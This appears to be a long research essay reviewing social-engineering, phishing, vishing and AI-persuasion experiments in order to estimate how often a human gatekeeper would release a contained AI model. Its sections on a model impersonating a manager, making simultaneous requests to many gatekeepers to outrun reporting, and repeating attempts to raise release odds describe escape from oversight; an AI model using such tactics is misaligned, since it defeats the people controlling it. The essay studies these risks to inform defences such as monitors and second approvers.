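Of these studies, Hofling's had the most explicit rules and the highest compliance with requests to break them. It shows that a written rule can fail almost completely when everyone is used to breaking it, though the studies' settings differ too much to show that explicit rules are useless. If the engineer's organisation forbids network access during tests, but her colleagues open a connection whenever a deadline is close, a request from the model to do the same will look like ordinary work, and she will seem difficult if she refuses.

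The engineer may have an advantage because she can consult someone before she answers. Bullée's staff were at work in a university building, but they were on the phone. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson argue that people feel they have to respond quickly in a live conversation, while an email gives them time to think. A contained model normally makes its requests in writing, so the engineer can leave one unanswered until she has spoken to a colleague. She loses some of that advantage if the model can talk to her by voice, or if her team treats a slow answer as a failure.

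Familiarity can help or hinder a gatekeeper. Hofling's nurses were used to telephone orders but didn't know the drug, so the request seemed routine and they had only the label to go by. Rank and Jacobson's nurses knew the drug and could see what was wrong with the order. An engineer who approves forty software packages a day, most of which she has never heard of, is closer to Hofling's nurses. Seeing fewer requests, each with a clear account of what it would allow the model to do, would probably help her more than another reminder to be vigilant.

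The evidence supports the fairly strong conclusion that ordinary staff can often be talked into breaking a rule. When a stranger with a plausible story asked employees in Bullée's experiments for something they shouldn't have given, roughly 40% to 60% of those who hadn't been warned complied. Warnings reduced the rate but didn't bring it close to zero over the full samples. The callers in the telephone experiment were undergraduates with a script, and none of the callers or visitors were professional criminals or superhuman persuaders.

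Those rates are not a good estimate for trained guards who know exactly what they are guarding. Nearly everyone who knocks on an office door is honest, and a university would be unpleasant to work in if its staff treated every visitor as a thief. These employees were expected to be helpful, and the nurses were expected to carry out doctors' orders. A gatekeeper's job is partly to refuse requests, and an organisation can choose her for that, rehearse difficult requests with her and praise her when she turns one down. The warned employees had only general advice about scams, and none of these experiments tested people who knew that a particular adversary would try to deceive them. Such people would probably comply much less often, but we can only guess how much less.

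Knowing the adversary also helps only if the gatekeeper can tell which requests come from it. If the model can send a message that appears to come from her manager, she may not suspect that the model sent it. She is then in much the same position as the Twente researchers who thought they were talking to technical support, or the help-desk workers whom criminals fool by posing as employees.

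## Phishing trials, with and without AI

Phishing trials are by far the largest experiments on how people at work respond to a deceptive request, because a researcher who could visit 118 offices in person can email a fake security notice to 15,000 employees. In the newest trials, an AI writes the messages.

In a typical trial, researchers write harmless messages that look like real phishing. They randomly assign people to receive different messages or different kinds of training. Each message contains a link unique to its recipient, so a server can log who clicks it. The link leads either to a page that reveals the exercise or to a fake login page that tests whether the recipient will try to log in.

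### Opening, clicking, typing a password, reporting

The success rate of a phishing message depends on what researchers count as success. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a trial at a university, 684 people received AI-written emails. Of these, 452 opened the email, 87 (12.7%) clicked the link and 35 (5.1%) entered data. The click rate also depended heavily on the email's story. Emails written as if from a supervisor to a subordinate got clicks from 46 of 241 people, while a more common type of phishing email, also written by AI, got one click from 216 people.

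Some trials also count how many people report the message to their security team. This number can't be worked out from the click rate, because many people neither click nor report, and some click first and report afterwards. Clicking on a link is a bit like a gatekeeper opening a request to see what it is about. Typing in a password is closer to granting the request, and reporting the message is like raising the alarm.

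### A message from a friend

The early trial *Social Phishing*, by Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005), used the stricter measure. The researchers collected the names of students' friends from social networking sites and sent 487 Indiana University students an email that seemed to come from one of those friends. The email linked to a page that asked for their university password, though the page's address clearly didn't belong to the university. A control group of 94 students got the same message from a stranger with a university email address. The researchers checked the passwords against the university's login system without storing them.

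When the message seemed to come from a friend, 72% of recipients entered a valid password, compared with 16% in the control group. The messages were otherwise the same, so the 56-point difference is due to the apparent sender. The 72% rate may not apply to students in general, because the researchers picked people who had revealed a lot about themselves online.

A programming error in another version of the email showed how little the content mattered. The 260 recipients got a message addressed to someone else and supposedly written by themselves, and 53% still entered their password. Afterwards, the researchers opened a blog where students could comment anonymously. Nobody admitted to having been fooled, and many wrote that they never would be.

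An engineer guarding a contained model would be in the same position as the 487 students if the model could write to her under a colleague's name.

### How a low rate adds up

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 randomly chosen employees of a large company for 15 months, during which the company sent each of them eight fake phishing emails. The employees knew that the company sometimes ran such exercises, but not that they were part of a study. They clicked on 5.7% of the emails, but 32.1% of the employees clicked at least once, and 25.4% did something dangerous at least once, such as submitting their login details.

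These figures allow a rare check on the formula for repeated attempts, which assumes that attempts are independent. If every employee had had the same 5.7% chance of clicking on each email, about 37% would have clicked at least once. If a few employees had clicked on every email and the rest on none, the figure would have been about 6%. The actual figure was 32.1%, much closer to the first case. Some people did click repeatedly, including one who fell for six of the eight emails, but an organisation could not have solved its problem by moving a few gullible employees to other work.

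The numbers were worse at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight monthly rounds of fake emails to 19,789 employees. After the first month, 9.7% had clicked on a link, and by the eighth, 56% had. Hundreds of people avoided the first seven emails and then clicked on the last one, so avoiding past phishing emails is only weak evidence that someone will avoid the next.

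The success rates of the ten emails in this trial varied widely. The least successful, about an Outlook password, fooled 1.8% of its recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. An email on a similar theme, enrolling for benefits, fooled only 7.6%. Experiments that measure how often gatekeepers release an AI could have the same problem. Two experimenters who each tried a single request on equally careful staff could get release rates of 2% and 31%, and neither figure would be reliable as a general release rate.

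### Lessons that people close after ten seconds

Many organisations use fake phishing emails for training as well as measurement. An employee who clicks on the link lands on a page that explains the mistake and how to avoid it. At UC San Diego Health, four randomly chosen groups got different versions of this page, and a control group got an ordinary error message. On average, the trained groups' failure rate in later tests was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Staff also had to take a yearly security course, and those who had finished it recently did no better than those who had taken it long before.

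One reason is that people hardly looked at the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who got one and didn't finish it. Ho and colleagues argue that the lesson itself probably helped, because people who finished a non-interactive version showed no such improvement. But more careful people may also be more willing to work through an interactive exercise.

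In the 15-month trial, training seems to have done harm. Employees sent to a training page after a mistake clicked 3,593 times in total, while a group of the same size that got no training clicked 3,087 times. Lain and colleagues suggest that the page may have given people a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them. The effect went in opposite directions in the two trials, but neither found a large benefit.

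These results look much worse than those from the Twente experiments, where a warning reduced the share of staff who handed over their keys by 25.5 percentage points. But the researchers there warned a whole group before anyone asked for a key. A training page reaches only people who have just clicked, and they usually want to get back to work.

Warnings on the emails worked far better. For two thirds of the employees in the 15-month trial, the company added a notice at the top of the fake emails saying that the message looked suspicious. Employees clicked on about 10% of the emails without the notice and about 3.5% of those with it. A longer notice that listed the reasons for suspicion worked no better than a short one.

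A similar notice on a model's more suspicious requests would probably help a gatekeeper more than an annual course. But marking the emails was easy in the trial, because the company knew which ones were fake and could mark them all. A real monitor would miss some dangerous requests and flag some harmless ones, and people who see too many false alarms may learn to ignore the notices.

### AI against human experts

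In 2024, a small trial suggested that AI could already write phishing emails as well as specialists. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors a message to its recipient. They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offered each a $5 gift card or donation, and assigned them at random to four groups:

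| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Adapted from ordinary spam (control) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The gap between the control email and the other three is too large to be due to chance. The tie between AI and the experts is much less certain, because with about 25 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be as large as 28 percentage points in either direction.

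The experts and the AI also used different methods. The experts wrote one email about research opportunities and sent it to everyone in their group. The AI searched the web for each person's projects and interests and wrote a separate email for each. The trial therefore shows that AI emails tailored to each person can do about as well as a good general email by experts, but not what the experts could have done with the same information. Collecting it and writing an email took them about 34 minutes per person, though, while the AI did the job for about four cents.

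The click rates are also hard to apply to other settings. The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails as part of a university study, so an email offering research work would not have seemed out of place. But only 60 of the 101 clicked or claimed their gift card within a week, and some of the rest may never have seen the email. If so, the click rate among people who read it was higher than 54%.

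The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), reports the same 101 participants and the same click rates, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

### Older volunteers

In collaboration with Reuters journalists, Heiding and Lermen tested AI-written emails on 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California (*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, 2025). They sent each volunteer one to three emails. Twelve people clicked on a link (11%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 19%).

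The trial had no control group, so it can't show whether AI made the emails more effective. According to the Reuters article, republished by Carrier Management (2025), the reporters generated several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work. Human judgment therefore contributed to the result, though a criminal might select emails the same way. The volunteers also knew they were taking part in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful.

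The article mentions, for comparison, that 5.8% of the test emails that clients of the security firm Proofpoint sent to their own employees succeeded. The corresponding rate for the seniors is 4.5% (12 of 268 emails), since the 11% figure is a share of people. The populations are too different for this to prove anything about AI, but there is no sign here that the AI-written emails were unusually dangerous.

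One of the twelve, an 85-year-old retired physician named Thomas Gan, clicked on an email about discounts for seniors. He couldn't explain why, and told Reuters, "I don't really need a discount."

### Personalised emails to 7,741 university staff

The best evidence on AI-written spear phishing is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), in which 7,741 staff of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany received emails. For some staff, an AI looked them up by email address, wrote a profile of each and composed a personal message. Others received a generic email written by either an AI or a person. For 100 people, a researcher with expertise in phishing spent five minutes reading about each target and two minutes writing the email.

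The personalised AI emails got clicks from 10.0% of recipients, compared with 3.7% for the generic AI email and 4.1% for the generic human one. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by AI almost triples the click rate. But the groups were not fully random. The AI could only write personal emails to people with some public information online, while most of the generic emails went to people with none. Fortunately, the researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison:

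| Email | Clicked, people with public information | Clicked, people without |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a human | 24% | not sent |
| Personalised by AI | 10% | not sent |
| Generic, written by AI | about 7% | 3% |
| Generic, written by a human | about 5% | 4% |

Among people with public information about them, the personalised AI emails were about one and a half times as effective as the generic AI email and twice as effective as the generic human one. Much of the apparent threefold effect of personalisation therefore came from differences between the recipients.

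The human expert did far better than the AI in the Braunschweig trial, whereas the two tied in the 2024 trial. This is probably because the Braunschweig trial compared a stronger human effort with a weaker AI. Its expert wrote to each person individually, while the AI was a set of small models that the researchers ran on their own hardware. In the 2024 trial, the humans sent everyone the same email, and the AI was one of the best models of its time. More capable models would probably close at least part of the gap. The expert's 24% is also uncertain, because it is based on 99 delivered emails and could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 34%.

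More information didn't always help the AI. Staff with the longest profiles clicked only 6.3% of the time, about half as often as those with short or medium ones. The AI tended to paraphrase long profiles and stray from their details, which made the emails vaguer. Staff with long profiles may also be warier, though they were only slightly less likely than other staff to click on the generic emails.

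All the staff had received a notice about phishing training a week before the emails began, with links to advice and an instruction to delete anything suspicious. One in ten still clicked on the personalised AI emails. This is evidence against the argument that gatekeepers will be safe because they know to expect manipulation.

### Choosing "open link" in a survey

Two other studies from 2026 asked people what they thought of personalised messages without trying to deceive them. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers described their job, a colleague and a shared project. An AI then used some or all of these details to write roughly eight phishing emails for each worker. The workers knew the emails were simulated phishing. For each one, they chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

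People chose to open the link in 36.9% of the 1,436 evaluations. The share rose from 31.9% when the AI knew only the person's workplace to 43.0% when it also knew about a colleague and a project. Details that didn't fit made people less likely to open the link. One worker, told by the AI to bring lesson plans, objected, "I don't do lesson plans".

The 36.9% records what workers said they would do, and it is nearly four times the rate at which staff in Braunschweig clicked on personalised AI emails in their own inboxes. The workers in the survey had to read every message and choose an answer, while many people never open a real phishing email. Choosing "open link" also carried no risk. In the Dutch and American experiments on keys, software and drug orders, however, people predicted far less compliance than the researchers observed, so no simple correction can convert what people say they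 would do into a reliable estimate of their behaviour.

The survey's differences between versions are more useful than its overall rate, because the same people judged every version. Among responses rejecting the link, the share in which people chose to report the email fell from 37% to 28% as the AI used more personal details, and more people chose just to delete it. If people behave this way at work, tailored messages will fool more of them and give the security team fewer warnings.

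In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) used AI to write phishing emails based on people's public Instagram posts. Human raters found these emails less suspicious than real phishing emails from a database, but the researchers never sent them to anyone. The real emails were also not matched for personalisation, so the study can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of personalisation.

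### From a click to a release

Low success rates also add up with gatekeepers, whether an AI approaches many of them once or a few of them repeatedly over many months. A release rate that looks reassuring in a one-hour experiment could be disastrous over a year of daily requests.

But phishing rates are a poor guide to how often a gatekeeper would release an AI. A click takes only a second's inattention, and Gan didn't even have to want what the email offered. Employees also have to open emails from strangers to do their jobs, while a gatekeeper has a duty to refuse. If a release requires her to read a request, write down why she is granting it and change a firewall rule, she has several chances to notice that something is wrong.

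Phishing trials are a better guide if the gatekeeper's organisation has reduced a release to one button in a long queue of similar requests. The testers who approved a dangerous command 86% of the time in Anthropic's study were in roughly that position. Adding a second step helps, but many people still complete it. In the 15-month trial, 73% of clicks led to a dangerous action such as entering a password, and in the university trial of AI-written emails, 40% of the people who clicked went on to enter data. People who have taken one step tend to take the next, so a second check probably works best if it comes later or if someone else does it.

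Gatekeepers also have an advantage over ordinary phishing victims because one report could end the attack. Employees in the 15-month trial reported 9.4% of the fake emails, more than they clicked on. Suppose an AI approaches gatekeepers one at a time, each gives in 5.7% of the time and reports it 9.4% of the time, and the first report gets the AI shut down. Its chance of release would be at most about 38%, however many gatekeepers it approached. Without reporting, the chance would approach 100% as the number of gatekeepers grew.

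That protection depends on the attempts coming one after another. In Jagatic and colleagues' trial, 70% of the successful logins came within the first twelve hours, so a warning a day later would have been too late for most of them. Many copies of a model, each with its own gatekeeper, could make their requests at once. An organisation can restore the protection by delaying every grant of access long enough for a report to arrive, which is easy for a software package and harder for an urgent repair.

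The AI in these trials also couldn't answer a hesitant recipient's questions or try another argument. A contained model could do both if its gatekeeper wrote back.

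## Experiments in which an AI asked a person to act

Since 2024, researchers have run a few experiments in which an AI talks with someone and then asks for something, such as a password or access to their files. Of all the experiments on people, these are the closest to a contained model asking its gatekeeper for release.

### A secretary and three phone calls

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues built ViKing, a system that makes phone calls without human help. ("Vishing" is phishing by voice.) A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, composed the replies and a synthetic voice spoke them. The researchers paid 240 people, recruited through the research website Prolific, to play a secretary at an invented company. Each secretary had public information about the company, such as its opening hours, and sensitive information, including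 senior managers' direct phone numbers and the secretary's own password and social security number.

ViKing called each secretary three times. Two of the calls were harmless. In one, for example, it posed as a courier who needed the company's address. In the other call, which could come first, second or third, ViKing used a pretext to ask for the chief executive's direct number, the password or the social security number. Of the 240 secretaries, 124 (52%) disclosed the information.

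The secretaries were in four groups of 60, which got different warnings:

1. The researchers told the first group only to play the part and be professional.
2. They also told the second group that secretaries shouldn't give sensitive information to unknown callers.
3. They gave the third group examples of what to withhold, including direct phone numbers, social security numbers and passwords.
4. They showed the fourth group a new video, which stressed caution and explained that the company had already suffered attacks by phone and that employees had a responsibility to protect its information.

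| Group | Disclosed | Phone number | Password | Social security number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No warning | 46 of 60 (77%) | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 2. General warning | 35 of 60 (58%) | 17 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| 3. Warning with examples | 23 of 60 (38%) | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| 4. Warning about past attacks | 20 of 60 (33%) | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The 77% figure is the least relevant to a gatekeeper, because nobody had told the first group to keep anything secret, and secretaries should usually be helpful. The third and fourth groups had much clearer instructions, and a third or more of them still gave the information away. The true rate for the fourth group could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 46%, because it had only 60 people.

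The general warning seems to have protected passwords but not the phone number. Most people know that a password is secret, but they may not realize that a manager's number is sensitive until someone tells them. Disclosures of the phone number fell from 17 of 20 to 8 of 20 when the warning included examples. A gatekeeper told only not to give the model "unsafe access" could make the same mistake with a settings file or a shared folder, so she probably needs a list of what counts as unsafe.

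The difference between the last two groups is only three people, so the study can't show whether hearing about past attacks helped. The researchers also ran the four groups one after another instead of assigning people to them at random, though it's hard to see why people who signed up slightly later would be so much more discreet.

About a quarter of the secretaries refused outright. Another 48 put the caller off, for instance by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or asking for the request by email, and three gave made-up information. ViKing's instructions were to deflect objections without insisting too much and to end the call if the secretary seemed unwilling to help, whereas a contained model could ask again the next day.

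The warnings may also have made people too cautious. In the later groups, some secretaries refused to share even public information with harmless callers. Figueiredo and colleagues don't report how many, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better judgment and how much from refusing everyone.

ViKing's impersonation of a human caller was far from perfect. It often left silences of about two seconds, and in one call it introduced itself by the secretary's own name. When the participants learned that the callers were AI, 82% said they had realised it immediately or after a few exchanges. Even if some of them were judging in hindsight, the numbers imply that at least a third of all participants both recognised the AI and gave it the secret, though perhaps not in that order. This suggests that a gatekeeper, who always knows she is dealing with an AI, isn't much protected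 by that knowledge. However, people who found the voice more realistic disclosed the secret somewhat more often.

The study had no human callers and no calls that made the same request without a persuasive story, so it can't show how much the AI's persuasion contributed. The role-play also makes the results harder to interpret. One participant, who worked for an IT company that never gives out its chief executive's number, gave one out in the game and commented, "I wasn't sure I did the right thing." The caller may have overcome a habit this person had learned at work, or the person may not have applied the habit because the number was fictional and the job lasted fifteen minutes.

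### Links, email addresses and code

Google DeepMind's "hidden agenda" tests, from 2024, asked people to do things on their own computers. The researchers told participants from Prolific that they would chat with a bot designed to help them learn new things. They gave the bot a secret goal, which was to get the participant to click a suspicious link, look up the email address of a paper's first author, or run some deliberately unreadable code in their browser. They measured the share of participants who did so:

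| Model | Clicked the link | Found the address | Ran the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 18% | 18% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36% | 12% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34% | 9% | 11% |

Running unknown code is the most dangerous of the three actions and the most similar to releasing an AI. Far fewer participants ran the code than clicked the link, but about as few looked up an academic's email address, which is harmless. Both tasks take more effort than a click, so many participants may have skipped them to avoid the effort rather than out of caution.

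The tests had no control group in which a bot made the same request without trying to persuade. The researchers thought the models succeeded partly because people trust studies on Prolific not to harm them. An engineer might likewise trust a test environment and approve a connection because it's "only a test".

The researchers measured rapport separately by having people chat with the same models as if with an old friend. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 2 scored highest, with about 80% of people reporting a personal connection. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored only 65% but got the most clicks. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but the model that builds the most rapport isn't necessarily the one that gets the most people to act.

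Google DeepMind has since changed its approach. The safety summary in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the report on its next generation of models, did not list persuasion as a risk area. That September, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the framework it uses to decide when a model's abilities have become dangerous. It now relies on the studies that Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, including for Gemini 3 Pro.

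The experiments involved 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, who considered a question about public policy, finance or health. Some discussed it with a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model with the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive. A control group read information cards that favoured one side, so the comparison measures what the conversation added to one-sided information. Afterwards, participants had two chances to commit to an action, one in principle and one with money.

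The model changed both beliefs and behaviour. But Akbulut and colleagues found that how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, so an organisation can't judge the danger to its gatekeepers just by counting manipulative messages. These studies are much better experiments than the hidden agenda tests, but their tasks are less like a gatekeeper's decision because supporting a policy or choosing an investment doesn't break a security rule.

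### An assistant with a hidden goal

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the engineer's situation. In the experiment, 120 people from Prolific made four decisions, each with the help of an AI. They chose between two job candidates, between two business strategies and between three investment funds. In the fourth task, they set up a website with a coding agent, which needed some access to their files.

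In two of the four tasks, chosen at random, the AI was honest, so that participants wouldn't assume they were being manipulated. In the other two, it had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate or pick a fund that earned the broker a high fee. The coding agent's hidden goal was to get permission to read and change everything in the participant's home directory, the folder that holds all of a user's personal files.

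The AI with a hidden goal achieved it in 65.4% of cases. Half the experiment tested a defence in which a second AI, the "warden", read the conversation and privately warned the participant when it detected manipulation. The warden couldn't block anything, and participants were free to ignore it. With the warden, the success rate fell to 30.4%.

In the file-access task, the warden reduced the adversary's success rate by 39 percentage points. Success rates without a warden were similar across the four tasks, so roughly two thirds of people probably granted access to the home directory without the warden and about a quarter with it. These figures are rough because each participant met a dishonest AI in only two of the tasks, which leaves about 60 file-access decisions across both conditions. The reduction was still statistically significant, as it was for the investment and business decisions.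 For hiring, the reduction was 19 points and not significant.

The warden also made people more suspicious of honest AIs, which succeeded 8.6 percentage points less often when the warden was present. In the file task, this did less harm than the drop implies, because participants who turned down a justified request for a folder usually offered something narrower, such as uploading the one file the agent needed. A good gatekeeper should do the same. If a model asks for a network connection because it lacks a software package, she can fetch the package herself.

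The warden (Gemini 2.5 Flash) was a weaker model than the one it was watching (Gemini 3 Flash), which is encouraging for organisations that will have to supervise models more capable than any they fully trust. But people still made the wrong decision nearly a third of the time when a warden was reading every message. The warden's advice was optional, so a person who had come to trust the coding agent could disregard it. An organisation could instead require a second person to approve any request the warden flags.

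Each participant met a dishonest AI twice. For one of those meetings, Wachowiak and colleagues gave the AI the participant's personality scores and answers to questions about their knowledge. This made no significant difference in any task, and almost exactly none in the file task. In the Braunschweig phishing trial, by contrast, emails based on people's work and interests did better than generic ones. Knowing what someone is working on may be more useful than knowing how agreeable they are, but the warden study was too small to rule out a moderate effect from knowing someone's personality.

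The 65.4% compliance rate doesn't measure how much persuasion added. The honest coding agent asked for less access, so no group received a plain request for the whole home directory, which some participants would surely have granted. In the scenario that best fits a gatekeeper, a confined AI asks its safety operator for internet access. The researchers tested that scenario only on other models standing in for people.

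### A week of friendly messages

Those conversations were all short, but Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had an AI build trust for a week before it asked for anything. Their paper, *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, is about romance-baiting scams, in which criminals befriend or court someone online for weeks and then talk them into a fraudulent investment.

Gressel and colleagues told volunteers that they would exchange text messages with two people for seven days, but one of the two was an AI instructed to pass as human. Both partners followed the same broad plan for building trust, and neither was allowed to turn the conversation romantic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The researchers reported that 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human.

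Only 22 people completed the study, and about ten installed the AI's app while four installed the human's. The researchers call the difference significant, but every volunteer got both requests, so that depends on how many people installed both apps. If everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.03. If even one person installed only the human's app, the p-value rises to 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

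The human partner also recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, each with its own pretext, and some people may have preferred the tool. The human partners were university employees who had six hours of training and did this as part of their ordinary work. Professional scammers have months of practice and much stronger reasons to succeed, because many are trafficking victims whose bosses threaten them if they miss their targets.

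The evidence that people trusted the AI more is stronger. It scored higher on the combined trust scale (p = 0.007), and participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. It was always available and showed constant interest, which is hard for an employee with other things to do. "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," one participant wrote afterwards. A gatekeeper would know she was talking to an AI, but a helpful, patient model could still win her trust over months of work.

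Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations. All 34 of those they interviewed from late 2024 onwards mentioned daily use of ChatGPT, mostly to translate messages, polish them or draft replies. The gangs let AI help with the friendly conversation, but left the final stage, in which the victim hands over large sums, to their most skilled human staff. Insiders considered that stage too important to automate, though their views may have changed since then, as the models have improved a great deal.

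### How often people approve without any persuasion

To judge how much an AI's arguments matter, we need to know how often people say yes to an AI that doesn't argue. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the best available estimate. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant as it dealt with their email, a trip and some purchases. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven went beyond those tasks, and participants should have refused them. The assistant described each action neutrally and did not try to persuade.

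One group had to approve or deny each of the assistant's actions. They allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the unnecessary ones, so they could tell the difference, but not reliably. Most (88%) let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but 35% let it read their private messages and 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

For a second group, another AI approved routine actions and passed the rest on to the participants. It passed on all seven unnecessary actions, and participants approved 46.1% of them. A third group first set their own rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 66.8% of the unnecessary actions.

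Some of that increase comes from the design, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those requests and couldn't turn them down. But even if we count the automatic refusals, 60% of the unnecessary actions in the third group went ahead, compared with 40% in the first. Yan also recruited part of the third group later, so the assignment wasn't fully random. Writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. An organisation that requires the model to ask first still has to decide whether to approve each request.

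Comparing Yan's 40.3% with the 65.4% in the warden study suggests that a large part of the compliance in these experiments would have happened without clever arguments. But the 25-point difference isn't a valid estimate of how much persuasion adds, because the people, the tasks and the requests were all different. Approval in Yan's first group alone varied by much more than 25 points, from 21% to 88%, depending on the action.

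Developers who work with real agents approve almost all permission requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of the requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Anthropic later gave a figure of 97%. Most of these requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They can reject a plan over taste as well as safety, but people do seem to think harder about a proposal when they see fewer of them and it explains what will happen.

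According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either switched off Claude Code's permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom.

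In the experiment where paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 1,053 commands, the testers blocked only six that the check had missed. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

Anthropic removes everything the agent has written in its own defence before the check runs, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The check receives only the user's requests and the action the agent is attempting. When the developers tried including the agent's messages, the check became worse at catching actions that went too far. Even without them, it missed 17% of 52 real cases of this kind, mostly because it misjudged what the user had agreed to.

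A human gatekeeper could similarly decide whether a connection is acceptable before she reads why the model wants it. She would sometimes turn down a good request because she didn't know the reason for it, but she could then ask a colleague who knows the task instead of asking the model.

### What these participants lacked

A gatekeeper has more to lose than anyone in these experiments. ViKing's secretaries guarded invented secrets, and Yan's participants supervised an assistant that couldn't access their real accounts. The hidden agenda tests involved people's own computers, but they don't show that a real risk makes people careful, because few participants ran the code and few looked up the harmless email address either.

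None of the participants had serious training. The best-prepared group in the ViKing study had only watched a short video, and nobody practised turning down a difficult request. Results from the study's four groups suggest that specific instructions help a lot and that more warnings may soon add little.

Probably the most important difference is that a gatekeeper knows from the start that the AI might be her adversary. In the warden study, people had no particular reason to distrust the AI until the warden gave them one, after which the adversary's success fell by more than half. But a gatekeeper knows only that the model might one day try to deceive her, and nearly all its requests are honest. ViKing's fourth group had the same kind of general knowledge, and a third of them gave in.

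The participants also had no colleagues, because the company was fictional. The 48 secretaries who put ViKing off were still trying to involve a colleague. If they had been able to hand the call to a real security officer, the officer might have ended the attack or might have trusted the secretary's account of the caller. No experiment has yet tested an AI on two people who can talk to each other.

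All four advantages should make a gatekeeper less likely to comply than these participants. But the AIs were weak by current standards. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, ViKing had instructions not to press too hard, and only the scam study lasted longer than one session. ViKing's lowest rate, 33%, is therefore neither a fair estimate for a trained gatekeeper nor an upper limit on what a better model could achieve. Even if a gatekeeper's advantages cut that rate tenfold, to 3.3%, a model that made fifty independent attempts would have about an 82% chance of being released at least once.

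## Can AI out-persuade skilled people?

Ordinary fraud is a fair guide to what a gatekeeper will face unless AI is more persuasive than human con artists, in which case fraud understates the danger. The experiments in which an AI asked people to act provide little evidence on whether it is, because only the week-long scam study compared the AI with human persuaders, and it had just 22 participants.

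Much larger experiments have compared AI with people, though most measured opinions rather than actions. In those run up to mid-2025, AI and people were about equally persuasive. In the largest, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026, AI was more persuasive than every group of people, including one with four world champion debaters.

### Level on average

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared language models directly with human persuaders. Together, the studies had 17,422 participants and provided twelve comparisons. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, that difference would be half a point.

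Although the average is near zero, AI is probably more persuasive than people in some settings and less persuasive in others, because about 76% of the variation between the results came from real differences between the studies and not from chance. It is less clear which differences mattered. Hölbling and colleagues tested the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message, and none had a significant effect on its own. Together, these factors explained most of the variation, and single messages did worse than conversations. But that analysis fitted five effects to twelve results, and with so few results, it would often seem to explain a lot even if the factors were irrelevant.

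The average also reflects older AI models, often in a limited role. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In seven of the twelve, the AI wrote one message and never had to answer an objection.

### A debate and a quiz

Three of the seven studies are more relevant to a gatekeeper because participants could argue back. These include a debate experiment and a quiz experiment.

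In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly assigned side for about ten minutes, against either another participant or GPT-4, and rated their agreement with the proposition before and after. Some human and AI opponents received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics.

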